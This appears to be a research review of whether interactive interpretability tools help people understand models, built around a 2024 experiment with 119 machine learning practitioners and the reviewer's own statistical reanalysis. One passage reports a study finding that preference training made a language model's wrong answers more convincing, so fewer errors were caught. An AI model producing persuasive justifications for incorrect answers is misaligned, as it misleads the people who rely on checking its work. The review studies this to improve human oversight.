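Suppose a user believes that the model would predict death for the first-class Titanic passenger if the passenger were 70. One tool lets the user enter that age and see the prediction. Another has twenty charts that the user can filter and sort, including a partial dependence plot for age and a ranking of features, but none shows the prediction for this passenger at 70.

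With the edit, a user can answer the question immediately, but they could spend far more time and thought on the charts without getting any closer to the truth. A static page listing the prediction for this passenger at 70 would work just as well as the edit.

Interactivity still has a practical advantage, because an interactive tool can provide whichever answer the user asks for, while nobody can print every answer in advance. With 14 features and ten alternative values for each, there are 140 ways to change one feature for one person and 9,100 ways to change two.

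However, a single edit settles only a narrow claim. Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no exit, and similarly, an edit to age that doesn't flip one prediction doesn't prove that age never matters. They also expect that highlighting one path would do little to help someone find the nearest of three exits, but that highlighting paths to all three would help. Similarly, someone looking for the smallest change that flips a prediction has to compare several edits.

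Users must also want to check. In the maze studies, participants had seen the AI make mistakes during training and had a specific suggestion to examine. The belief about the passenger's age, however, is the user's own. The illusion of explanatory depth is a problem for the cost-benefit account here, because people can't properly weigh the benefits of a check if they don't realise they might be wrong.

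Google's and Microsoft's tools let users make edits but also show them many charts, so the tools' poor results in the 2024 practitioner experiment are consistent with either view. One user of Microsoft's dashboard complained that it "required too many clicks for one small change". This may reflect general overload, but the clicks also added effort to the kind of edit that could have exposed a mistake.

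### Where the three views disagree

The table compares the case for interaction with the two competing views on four points. Some entries extend what the researchers wrote to questions they didn't address directly.

| Disputed point | Interaction prompts deliberation | Interaction adds effort | Cheap checking is what helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users engage? | Yes, because the tool answers their questions | Not for long, and often only to confirm a belief | If checking is easy and being right matters to them |
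| Can people spot a wrong explanation? | Yes, if they think carefully | Rarely, since they feel they understand | Only if they can check it against something |
| Do what-if probes inform? | Yes, they show how the model responds | Too little to justify the work | Yes, about specific claims |
| Does guided checking do better? | It may, but free exploration should also work | Yes, if it reduces the load | Yes, if it leads to a decisive check |

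The disagreement about engagement is partly about incentives. The maze bonuses suggest that people put in more effort when they have more to gain, so experiments with low stakes may underestimate how much users would engage at work. Kaur and colleagues accept that bonuses might help, but think they would have to be quite large to affect practitioners with full-time jobs. The cognitive forcing results don't settle the disagreement either. Buçinca and colleagues designed their interventions to make people think, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the interventions worked by making it take more effort to just accept the AI's answer.

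Written explanations may not help people spot errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model had solved competition-level maths problems correctly. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also read the model's justification. The justifications did not improve accuracy in this study, though the difference and the sample were both small.

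Zhu and colleagues also ran larger tests with AI models as judges. The most accurate models tended to write justifications that were among the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judges missed more errors. The researchers suspect that training a model on people's preferences makes its wrong answers more convincing. When judges read one small model's justifications, the share of errors they caught, among those they had missed when they saw only the answer, fell from 72% before preference training to 60% after it.

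People may judge an explanation better when they can compare it with something independent. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that participants who checked facts with an AI's help relied heavily on the underlying evidence. Some said they noticed errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, particularly when these didn't match the evidence.

The dispute over what-if probes is harder to resolve with the studies above. Chromik and colleagues' participants could invent loan requests and still did poorly on the test, but the study did not compare them with people who lacked that option. A fair test would also have to separate questions that one edit can settle from questions about the model's general behaviour, because if only easier checking helps, the probes should help much more with the first kind.

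Guided checking has some early support. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people judged a model's reasoning correctly 80.6% to 85.6% of the time with three interactive formats, compared with 73.5% with ordinary text. But the interactive formats also made the steps easier to follow, which could explain the gain.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, distinguish guiding users from only giving them more information. In interviews with nine people, they found that additional explanations from a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot did not reliably correct misreadings. They then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't support their conclusion, says why, and offers an explanation that answers their question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made users significantly better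 at recognising what an explanation could not show.

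## The direct test with 119 machine learning practitioners

In the 2024 practitioner experiment, Kaur and colleagues compared interactive interpretability tools with static ones, which the studies of meals, mazes and loan requests did not do. They also included a group with no tool. Each of the 119 participants was in one of five groups and answered the same five questions about a model that predicts income.

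The experiment came out of Kaur's doctoral research at the University of Michigan. In *Where are the Humans in Human-AI Interaction*, Kaur (2023) reports that practitioners either overuse or underuse interpretability tools, and argues that this is due to how people think as well as to the technology.

### Who took part and what they worked with

Kaur and colleagues advertised the study on Reddit, Twitter, Discord, Slack and mailing lists. Participants had to be over 18 and rate their own machine learning experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7, which ruled out 21 people. The researchers also removed seven responses whose answer to an open question looked like spam.

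The remaining 119 included 35 data scientists, 23 people who designed or developed software for machine learning systems, 22 researchers and 12 engineers. The other 27 listed their job only as "machine learning practitioner". On average, participants rated their experience at 4.5 and had practised machine learning for a little over three years. Everyone who finished received a $25 Amazon gift card, so nobody earned more by answering correctly.

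Before collecting data, the researchers registered their statistical tests and ten predictions, which kept them from choosing whichever test gave the most striking result. They also listed other measures, such as usability, that they would treat as exploratory.

Two groups had static charts, two had interactive tools, and one had neither.

| Group | People | Model | What participants had |
|---|---|---|---|
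| No tool | 25 | XGBoost | An ordinary notebook of code |
| Additive-model charts | 24 | Explainable Boosting Machine | Static charts of overall importance, each feature's effect, and single predictions |
| SHAP charts | 25 | LightGBM | The same three types of chart, made with SHAP |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | Explainable Boosting Machine | Microsoft's interactive tool |
| What-If Tool | 23 | LightGBM | Google's interactive tool, with SHAP attributions |

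XGBoost is a black-box method similar to LightGBM, and the researchers report that the two models' outputs matched. Each interactive tool also uses the same model as one of the static groups, so a difference between those two groups can't come from the model. It could still come from the amount of information shown rather than from interactivity, because both interactive tools show much more than the charts do.

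The no-tool group had no ready-made explanations. Kaur and colleagues meant this to be the hardest condition and worried that people would drop out, so they supplied code that ranks the features by importance and code that produces the numbers behind partial dependence plots without drawing the plots. They also linked to software for explaining single predictions, but participants had to get it working themselves. In effect, the experiment compares ready-made explanations with ones that practitioners have to put together.

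Participants worked in a Google Colab notebook, a web page where people can run and edit code, alongside an online survey where they answered the questions. The notebook contained the data, the model, the model's accuracy figures and an introduction to the tool their group had. The researchers combined the two because they couldn't have timed individual answers in an open-ended notebook, and with a survey alone, participants would have had no data to explore or interactive features to use.

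The test used the Adult Income dataset with two flaws. One was the planted age of 38 among the high earners. The other was in the original dataset, which records education twice, as a category and as a number.

### Five questions with tempting wrong answers

The questions covered common uses of interpretability tools:

1. If you had to remove one of these features from the model, which would it be?
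2. Which range of ages is most likely to have a high income?
3. Given this person's features and how much each one mattered, what did the model predict, and why?
4. Why did the model misclassify this person?
5. Which change to this low earner's features would make the model predict a high income?

Of the five questions, the fifth is best suited to a what-if probe, whereas someone can answer the third from a single static chart. Kaur and colleagues report only the average score across all five, so their results don't show whether the interactive tools helped with the fifth.

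Each question had five possible answers, in random order, and each answer was of a different type. For the third question, participants who had a tool saw a chart of the person's local attributions with the prediction cropped out. The no-tool group saw the chart only if they opened the question's hint. In paraphrase, the options were:

| Type of answer | Predicted income | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | High | Most features push the score up, and together they outweigh the ones that push it down |
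| Plausible and accurate | High | The partial dependence plots link this person's values with higher income |
| Visually plausible but wrong | Low | The baseline has a large negative influence |
| Plausible by rule of thumb but wrong | Low | The person has never married |
| Plainly wrong | Low | The negative influences add up to more than the positive ones |

The researchers based the two tempting wrong answers on well-known mental shortcuts. One is anchoring, or sticking with the first information noticed, which in this chart might be the long bar for the baseline. The other is availability, or using whatever comes to mind most easily, such as the idea that married people earn more. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the tempting answers depended partly on their own assumptions about income, but they tried to choose ones that practitioners had often mentioned in pilot studies.

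The accuracy score counts both of the first two types as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. On the third question, anyone who works out that the model predicted a high income gets the point, whichever reason they choose. The separate measure of answer type classifies answers as accurate, plausible or inaccurate, grouping all three plausible types together.

After the five questions, participants rated their mental effort and the usability of their setup. They also rated their confidence in their answers, how likely the data was to contain errors, and whether a bank could use it in 2022 to help decide on loans. Finally, they described how they had approached the task and said whether they had read any documentation or written any code.

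### Results in the five groups

The table gives the average for each group. The last three rows show how each group's answers divided among the three categories.

| Measure | No tool | Additive-model charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Hints used (0 to 5) | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.18 | 3.52 |
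| Accuracy | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Accurate answers | 55.2% | 32.5% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Plausible answers | 39.2% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| Inaccurate answers | 5.6% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

People without a tool scored 15 to 18 percentage points higher than each of the other four groups, and all four differences were statistically significant. They also took much longer, an average of about 20 minutes compared with three to five, though their times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes. Kaur and colleagues summarise the effect of the tools as five times less time and 17% lower accuracy, meaning 17 percentage points.

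Interactivity made no detectable difference to time, accuracy or type of answer. Users of the two interactive tools scored slightly lower than users of the static charts, but groups of 22 to 25 people are too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. All four groups with tools scored close to the 40% expected from random answering.

Users of the interactive tools reported significantly more effort than users of the charts and opened more than twice as many hints. On both measures, they averaged slightly higher than people who had no tool, but the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who switched from the charts to an interactive tool could therefore expect about as much work as with an ordinary notebook, but without the notebook's advantage in accuracy.

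Plausible answers were the most common type in every group that had a tool, while accurate answers were the most common in the group without one. Many of the plausible answers were wrong. Participants made most of these mistakes by choosing whatever looked most obvious in the chart, and fewer by relying on common assumptions about income.

The next table compares these results with the ten predictions. Predictions marked "a" are about static tools and those marked "b" are about interactive tools. For example, prediction 4b is that interactive tools would make people more accurate. Each result is relative to the no-tool group.

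| Number | Measure | Static, predicted (a) | Static, found | Interactive, predicted (b) | Interactive, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time | Less | Less | More | Less |
| 2 | Effort | Less | Less | Less | No clear difference |
| 3 | Hints | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| 4 | Accuracy | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| 5 | Type of answer | Plausible | Mostly plausible | Accurate | Mostly plausible |

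All five predictions about static tools held, and none of those about interactive tools did. (Kaur and colleagues swap the labels 4a and 5a when they discuss their results, but in their list of predictions, 4 is accuracy and 5 is the type of answer.)

The failures of 1b, 4b and 5b are the most damaging to the designers' hope because the results went the opposite way. The interactive tools did not hold people's attention longer than even the static charts did. Users of the Explanation Dashboard were the quickest, taking just over three minutes to answer five questions, which left little time to run probes, let alone deliberate about the results.

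### What the participants said

Users of the interactive tools often complained about the amount of information and the number of features. They called the tools "difficult to understand", "stressful" and "burdensome". One What-If Tool user found the notebook fairly intuitive but complained about all the colours, words and toggles in the tool, and thought getting insights out of it was almost too much of a burden. Another participant found the Explanation Dashboard buggy.

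Some practitioners appreciated having so much information but weren't sure how to interpret it, especially when the tool presented the same thing in several ways.

People with static charts, by contrast, found them easy and felt that they could understand everything very quickly. Some said that the charts agreed with their own understanding or with common sense. One user of the additive-model charts had seen similar datasets and models before, so they could guess which features would be related to income.

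These comments fit the researchers' view that static charts are too easy and interactive tools too hard. But they came from a single open question at the end of the survey, and people often can't say accurately why they chose an answer. The charts' users also couldn't have known that their quick understanding had led them to the wrong answer more than half the time.

### Exploratory findings on experience, usability and confidence

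Kaur and colleagues also looked for characteristics of people or setups that were associated with better answers. They had not made predictions about these, and they present the significance tests only as hypotheses for future work.

The researchers found no relationship between satisficing and experience with machine learning, with interpretability tools in general, or with the participant's particular setup. However, people who had spent more hours using interpretability tools chose fewer of the visually plausible wrong answers, though experience explained only about 9% of the variation. People with a better grasp of what their setup could do also chose fewer of these answers (a correlation of −0.27). Practice with charts plausibly helps people avoid misreading them but does less to correct their assumptions about who earns a high income.

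*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Kaur co-wrote, also found no advantage for experts. In it, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP charts to explore a model of the Titanic data, then answered ten questions whose options included plausible but incorrect answers. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The difference could easily be chance in such a small sample, but Naqvi and colleagues think the novices benefited from inspecting every chart closely while the experts skimmed.

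Both groups did far better than the 42.4% that SHAP users scored in the 2024 experiment. The scores aren't comparable, because the data and questions were different and everyone in the later study used SHAP. Its participants also had a tutorial, and a researcher sat in on each session and reminded them to think aloud. Sessions averaged 68 minutes, including interviews. Still, the later result suggests that practitioners can answer such questions well with static charts when they take their time.

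Kaur and colleagues' findings on usability are harder to interpret. People who rated their setup as more usable reported less effort and opened fewer hints. The researchers treat both as signs of satisficing, so they conclude that higher usability predicts more of it. But a well-designed tool should require less effort even from someone who is thinking carefully, so we can't tell from this finding whether people were satisficing or the tool was just easier to use.

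Practitioners with less usable setups were also more likely to choose plausible answers that were correct and wrong ones that fit a rule of thumb. Usability explained only 2% of the variation in choosing the correct answers and 6% in choosing the wrong ones.

People who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers and in their setup. They were also less willing to use the data and model in practice, and more likely to think that these contained errors. That suspicion was justified, since the researchers had planted an error. The correlations were all weak, between 0.25 and 0.30 in absolute value.

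These correlations pool all five groups, and the no-tool group was both the most accurate and more cautious in its ratings. Working without a tool might have made people more accurate and, separately, less confident, so the correlations don't show that doubt makes people more careful. To test that, researchers would need to compare more and less confident people who had the same tool, or make some users doubtful on purpose.

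### The researchers' explanation and advice

Kaur and colleagues think the no-tool setup worked because it was neither too easy nor too hard. Without ready-made charts, participants couldn't settle for the first thing they noticed. The hints and links kept the work manageable, which spared them the frustration that users of the interactive tools seemed to feel. Participants without a tool also read documentation and wrote their own code far more than the others, which the researchers suggest kept them invested enough to look carefully at the results.

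The difference in reading and coding and the difference in time both fit this explanation well, but the effort scores fit it less well. The explanation requires the interactive tools to have been harder than the notebook. On average they were, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. If the tools and the notebook were about equally tiring, the amount of effort can't explain why one group did so much better. How people spent their effort may have mattered more. Writing code to answer a question keeps attention on the model, whereas much of the effort of using a dashboard may go into finding the right menu.

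Kaur and colleagues' broadest advice is to design tools on the assumption that people will never attend to everything on the screen. They think new kinds of explanation and clearer presentation won't solve the problem, because both assume that people want all the information they can get, whereas practitioners settle for what seems good enough. The researchers would like tools to hold people's attention for as long as the notebook did, but with less effort. One of their ideas is to give interactive explanations a narrative, so that users follow a line of reasoning instead of choosing among unconnected features.

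They also suggest making tools a little less smooth to use. A tool could emphasise how uncertain the underlying data is, or draw attention to surprising results. They think interpretability tools could also encourage users to look deliberately for ways a system could fail, as organisations in critical fields do. The experiment tested none of these suggestions, which rely heavily on the exploratory link between doubt and accuracy. The cognitive forcing studies give the general idea some independent support, at least for decisions.

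### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

Bounded rationality is an abstract idea, so Kaur and colleagues can't be sure that time, effort, hints and answers capture it. Time was a particular problem because they wanted to include the exploration people did before answering each question, but found this hard to record. They also didn't compare how long people spent on the whole study. Small timing errors wouldn't remove a gap as large as the one between 20 minutes and four, but they do make the exact ratio less reliable.

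The researchers can't rule out that the study's design raised the effort and hint scores for the interactive tools, but they doubt it because participants commented positively on the combination of notebook and survey. However, someone could find the notebook easy and still struggle with a complicated tool they had only just opened inside it.

Practitioners normally choose their own models and tools and set them up to suit themselves, but the experiment gave everyone a fixed setup. The researchers say that how far the results generalise depends on how closely people's use of this setup matched the way they use their own. They suggest repeating the study inside organisations where everyone already uses the same tools. This would be especially informative about interactive tools, since regular users need much less effort to work with a dashboard's menus than newcomers do.

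The task was also narrow. Most practitioners have explored a dataset like this one, but rarely to answer five multiple-choice questions. Kaur and colleagues accept that other questions or an easier task might change the results, and that people might then spend more time interacting with the model, as the researchers had hoped. They also suggest that future studies compare tools using newer questionnaires designed for AI explanations.

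Finally, they defined practitioners very broadly, as people with some experience of machine learning, and relied on participants to rate that experience themselves. Naqvi and colleagues later found that self-ratings couldn't separate experts from novices, because almost everyone in their first round of recruitment rated their own abilities highly. They had recruited that round through Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on an objective test of AI knowledge. Interviews then showed that most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts.

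Participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey were probably less likely to use chatbots to answer it, because it appears to have run in 2022 and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that November. But Kaur and colleagues advertised in similar places, offered a gift card for finishing, and had no objective test or interview to catch people who overstated their experience.

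## Did the practitioners settle for plausible answers, guess, or leave the tools unused?

Kaur and colleagues think practitioners who had tools did badly because they settled for answers that seemed good enough. But the practitioners' scores would look much the same if they had guessed or answered without really using the tools. If they explored the model and still settled for plausible answers, interaction failed to make them deliberate. But if hardly any of them ran a what-if probe, we learn little from the experiment about what probing does.

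The paper doesn't compare the results with guessing, but it gives each group's average score and number of answers of each type. The calculations below are this report's own and use only those figures.

### What guessing would have produced

Each question had one accurate option, three that were plausible in some way and one that was plainly wrong. Someone guessing at random would therefore choose the accurate option 20% of the time, a plausible one 60% of the time and the plainly wrong one 20% of the time, and would score 40% on average.

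People who had a tool chose a plausible answer 280 times out of 470 (59.6%). Random answering would give 60%, so this rate is hard to treat as evidence that they settled for plausible answers.

A chi-square statistic measures how far the counts in a group are from the expected ones. For the Explanation Dashboard, the sum is:

(27 − 22)²/22 + (67 − 66)²/66 + (16 − 22)²/22 = 2.8

Random answering would produce a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time. The table gives counts of accurate, plausible and plainly wrong answers, in that order.

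| Group | Actual counts | Expected from guessing | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 69, 49, 7 | 25, 75, 25 | 99.4 |
| Additive-model charts | 39, 69, 12 | 24, 72, 24 | 15.5 |
| SHAP charts | 32, 69, 24 | 25, 75, 25 | 2.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 27, 67, 16 | 22, 66, 22 | 2.8 |
| What-If Tool | 21, 75, 19 | 23, 69, 23 | 1.4 |

The totals for SHAP and both interactive tools can't be distinguished from guessing. People with additive-model charts did somewhat better than guessers would, but this doesn't show that their charts were better than the other tools, because the four groups with tools don't differ clearly from one another (chi-square 9.5; the 5% threshold is 12.6).

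Users of the two interactive tools got 93 of 225 answers right, or 41.3%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, these users would have known only about 2% of the answers, though the figure could be as high as 13% allowing for sampling error. On the same assumption, the no-tool group would have known about 32%.

However, people can produce random-looking totals without guessing. Kaur and colleagues stress that satisficers don't choose at random, and some of their results support this. People who used static charts made most of their tempting mistakes by choosing the visually obvious answer, whereas guessers would have chosen the visual and rule-of-thumb answers equally often. Practitioners with tools were also more confident in their answers than the no-tool group, which suggests they weren't guessing, since people who guess usually know it.

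Combining scores from five different questions can also hide a pattern. If everyone answered two questions correctly and fell for a tempting answer on the other three, the average score would be exactly 40%. Something like this may have happened in the SHAP group. Its scores had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with the 21.9 expected from guessing, and guessing would produce a spread that small about one time in fifty. Scores bunch together like this when people tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. In both interactive groups, the spread was close to that of guessing (22.7 and 21.7). Counts for each question would help show whether this pattern occurred.

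### Where the extra mistakes came from

If people with tools were satisficing, they should have made more of the tempting mistakes and few of the plain ones. We can check this with the published figures. The no-tool group was 59.2% accurate, so 74 of its 125 answers were correct. Of these, 69 were of the accurate type, so the other 5 were plausible and accurate. The group gave 49 plausible answers in all, so 44 of them were wrong. The same steps give the figures for the other groups.

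| Group | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Plainly wrong | Tempting share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 74 (59%) | 44 (35%) | 7 (6%) | 86% |
| Additive-model charts | 53 (44%) | 55 (46%) | 12 (10%) | 82% |
| SHAP charts | 53 (42%) | 48 (38%) | 24 (19%) | 67% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 45 (41%) | 49 (45%) | 16 (15%) | 75% |
| What-If Tool | 48 (42%) | 48 (42%) | 19 (17%) | 72% |
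| Random answering | 40% | 40% | 20% | 67% |

Tempting mistakes made up 35% of answers without a tool (44 of 125), 42% with static tools (103 of 245) and 43% with interactive tools (97 of 225). The tools may have increased these mistakes, but a seven-point gap could easily be chance in samples of this size. The rise in plainly wrong answers, which weren't designed to be tempting, is much clearer. They rose from 6% of answers without a tool to 15% with one, which accounts for more than half of the 17-point loss in accuracy.

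The last column fits the satisficing account even less well. Two of the three wrong options were tempting, so people guessing at random would choose a tempting one in 67% of their mistakes. The SHAP group matched this figure, and the interactive groups were only slightly above it. The groups that most clearly favored tempting answers when they were wrong were the one with additive-model charts and, surprisingly, the one with no tool.

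Kaur and colleagues could reply that some plainly wrong answers were also honest misreadings. On the third question, the plainly wrong option was that the person's income was low because the negative influences outweighed the positive ones. Someone who tried to read the chart but added up the bars carelessly might believe that, without guessing or settling for a plausible story.

The wrong answers may also have been more tempting with some charts than with others. In the third question, the misleading visual feature was the baseline's large negative influence. The additive-model chart shows the baseline as its own bar, while SHAP's standard charts use it as a starting point, which makes it less noticeable. If the other questions had similar misleading features, this difference could help explain why tempting answers accounted for more of the mistakes in one static group than in the other.

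These details matter less for the comparison between static and interactive tools. Users given an interactive tool scored about two points lower on average than those given a static one (95% confidence interval from roughly ten points lower to six points higher). A large benefit from being given an interactive tool looks unlikely in this setting, but a small one remains possible.

### An answer key built on the researchers' assumptions

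Kaur and colleagues based the tempting answers partly on their own assumptions about income. Participants without a tool who answered wrongly mostly chose those answers, which suggests that people did find them tempting.

A bigger problem is that the scoring counts some good reasoning as merely plausible. On the third question, the option that was both plausible and accurate justified the prediction by comparing the person's values with the partial dependence plots. A practitioner who had studied those plots might well choose it. People in the no-tool group had less reason to choose it, because they had the numbers behind the plots but had to draw them themselves.

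Across all five questions, people with tools chose answers that were both plausible and accurate 80 times out of 470, compared with 5 out of 125 for people without tools. What-If Tool users chose them most often, 27 times out of 115. The paper's breakdown by answer type counts these correct answers as evidence that people preferred plausibility, so it makes the interactive tools look worse than they were. The accuracy score doesn't have this flaw, and the no-tool group still scored much higher on it.

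### How many independent answers there were

Kaur and colleagues report that answer types differed between the five groups (chi-square = 51.33), with an effect size of 0.47, which they call large. Repeating the test on all 595 answers gives the same chi-square, so their test treated every answer as independent. But 119 people gave five answers each, and one person's answers may resemble each other.

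The effect size, known as Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-square divided by twice the number of observations. (The two comes from the three answer types, minus one.) The printed value is close to what the formula gives for 119 observations:

√(51.33 / (119 × 2)) = 0.46

√(51.33 / (595 × 2)) = 0.21

The chi-square comes from 595 answers, so 0.21 is the right figure. By the usual rules of thumb, that is a medium effect.

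The difference between the groups is probably significant even if answers from the same person are correlated. A rough correction divides the chi-square by 1 + 4r, where r is that correlation. The result would stay significant unless r was above about 0.58, and there is little sign of a correlation that strong. If some participants had been consistently good and others consistently bad, accuracy scores within each group would have varied more than if the answers were independent, but none of the five groups shows much extra variation. The main comparison of accuracy avoids this problem because it uses one score per person.

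The same correction makes it harder to distinguish a group's answers from guessing. The three groups whose totals already looked random would still look random, and the evidence that people with additive-model charts did better than guessing would be weaker.

### Tools that people may not have used

Kaur and colleagues recorded when participants opened a hint and how long they took to answer, but they report no record of participants' actions inside the interactive tools. They asked participants how much they relied on their setup, but the answers don't show whether someone filtered the data or edited a row. We therefore don't know how many participants ran even one what-if probe.

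The times suggest that many practitioners made little or no use of the interactive tools. Users of the Explanation Dashboard averaged 3.25 minutes for five questions, or 39 seconds each, which included reading the question, five possible answers and often a hint. What-If Tool users averaged 56 seconds per question, the same as people with static SHAP charts. People without a tool took nearly four minutes.

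These times may leave out some exploration, which the researchers found hard to record. A participant who spent ten minutes exploring the dashboard and then answered quickly might look like someone who never opened it.

Other evidence also suggests that people underused the tools. Some participants said they made limited use of an interactive tool, to confirm what they already assumed. Users of interactive tools also did worst when asked to pick out their setup's capabilities from a list. People are unlikely to ask a tool for a counterfactual if they don't know it can generate one.

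But at least some participants tried. They rated the interactive tools as taking a lot of effort, opened more than three of the five hints on average, and complained about specific parts of the interface. Someone clicking through the survey at random would have had little reason to do this. Many people probably opened the tool, struggled with it, and then chose an answer without having worked it out. Kaur and colleagues' idea of "surviving" is similar, except that they think people fell back on rules of thumb. The answers show little sign of that, since rules of thumb should have led to more tempting mistakes and fewer plain ones.

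A good reply to the complaint about unused features is that a tool has failed if practitioners abandon it when they have a real question to answer, whatever it could do for someone more persistent. Medical researchers similarly distinguish the effect of prescribing a drug from the effect of taking it. Both matter, but they can differ greatly when many patients don't take the drug. The experiment estimates the effect of giving practitioners an interactive tool with a short introduction. It can't show how well people answer after they have used what-if probes, and the case for interaction depends largely on that.

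### The help that the no-tool group had

The no-tool group had quite a lot of help, so its success is not evidence that people understand models better without explanations. The first question asked which feature to remove, and these participants had code that ranked the features by importance. The second asked which age range was most likely to have a high income, and they had code for the partial dependence values. For the third, they could open a hint that showed the same kind of chart the other groups saw.

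The paper is inconsistent about this help. Its description of the methods mentions the code, but its discussion of the results says the researchers provided links and "no actual code". Kaur and colleagues think that writing and debugging code kept people invested in the task. If much of the code was already there, the benefit may have come instead from having a few relevant outputs without the distraction of a crowded screen.

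Kaur and colleagues would defend the setup as realistic, since practitioners without a special tool can still rank features with one line of code. They worried that people would drop out, but the paper reports only how many people each group ended up with, not how many started and dropped out. If careless participants were more likely to abandon the hardest version, those who remained would score better for reasons unrelated to the tools. The final groups were similar in size, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

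### What better-vetted practitioners did with static charts

The participants may also have scored at chance level because they knew too little about machine learning. This concern is more serious because Naqvi and colleagues, who recruited in similar places, had to discard a first round of participants, most of whom knew too little and were using generative AI.

Generative AI is unlikely to explain the 2024 results. Rule, Conrad and Kaur already described the large experiment in the past tense in *Understanding the Limits of Human Cognition When Using Machine Learning Systems*, a poster abstract for an April 2022 symposium, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

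In the abstract, Rule and colleagues write that interactive features "might ultimately hinder" data scientists, although the registered predictions were that such features would make people more accurate. They may have written this after seeing the data, but either way, the failed predictions may have surprised the team less than the 2024 paper suggests.

Unqualified participants could explain why so many scores were low, but they don't so easily explain why one group did much better. If the groups were recruited from the same pool, the no-tool group should have had a similar share of unqualified people, yet it scored 59%. This is the researchers' best defence, and only uneven dropout or an unlucky split of participants would undermine it.

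The 23 data scientists whom Naqvi and colleagues eventually studied scored an average of 74% to 81% with static SHAP charts, on questions that again covered what-if reasoning and misclassified cases. They spent about a third of their sessions, or roughly 21 minutes, exploring the charts. In the 2024 experiment, people with SHAP charts took less than five minutes to answer all five questions. This suggests that the low scores in 2024 had a lot to do with who took part, how long they looked at the charts or how much guidance they had.

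We can't tell from the later study which of these made the difference, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also have made people deliberate. The questions may have been easier too. The charts included a table comparing a passenger with similar passengers who got a different prediction from the model, which is close to giving people the results of what-if probes in advance.

The comparison between experts and novices is even less reliable than the small sample suggests. The stated cut-off for experts was 67% on the test of AI knowledge, but 7 of the 11 novices scored above it and one of the 12 experts scored only 45%. Naqvi and colleagues explain that they moved people between groups in rare cases when the interview contradicted the test. The interviews may well have been the better guide, but because about a third of the participants were in a group that didn't match their test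 score, the novices' lead of nearly seven points is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

Novices went back to the same charts repeatedly, and one reported checking them before answering because some results had been counterintuitive. Experts often looked closely at one chart, skimmed the rest and relied on their first impressions. Some therefore stopped early, as satisficers do, but the group still got about three-quarters of the questions right. They were also confident, averaging 6.1 out of 7, whereas accuracy went with self-doubt in the 2024 experiment.

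Everyone in the later study had the same static charts, so it can't show whether an interactive tool would have helped or hindered them. A direct test would give carefully screened practitioners either static charts or an interactive tool, allow them enough time, and record every probe they ran.

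## Can people tell accurate explanations from plausible ones without interaction?

To measure the benefit of interactive tools, we need to know how well people do when they can only look at or read an explanation. In the 2024 practitioner experiment, people with static charts scored barely above chance, but we can't tell whether they misread the charts or hardly looked at them. Other studies are more informative because the researchers knew something about the model that the participants didn't. In some, the researchers had built the decision rule themselves, and in others they had to experiment on the model to work out what it was doing, though in one study nobody knew which explanation was right.

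Better charts or more training might stop people from misreading accurate explanations. But people need evidence against a false explanation to reject it, and a static display may not contain any.

### Highlights that were correct by design

In the best-controlled study, from March 2026, Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Each line wandered at random over 200 points, and the researchers added a peak (for class A) or a valley (for class B) across 30 of them. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the added one by eye. A coloured overlay showed them where it was, but they still had to look at the line to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

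The researchers made the overlay less correct by sliding it sideways. At 70% correctness, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points were still in the right place, and the other nine fell on meaningless movement nearby. The colours looked the same at every level of correctness, and each participant saw only one level. Participants predicted the AI's answer 20 times for practice, seeing the actual answer after each prediction, and then 20 more times without feedback. Only the last 20 predictions counted, and guessing would score 50%.

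| Correctness of the overlay | Average score | People who described the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70% than at 85% or 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding collapses at some threshold between 100% and 70%. But scores can't fall much below 50% on this test, so a steady decline that leveled off near 50% would look much the same.

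Only some participants learned to predict the AI, which the averages don't show. With a fully correct overlay, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. When the overlay was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

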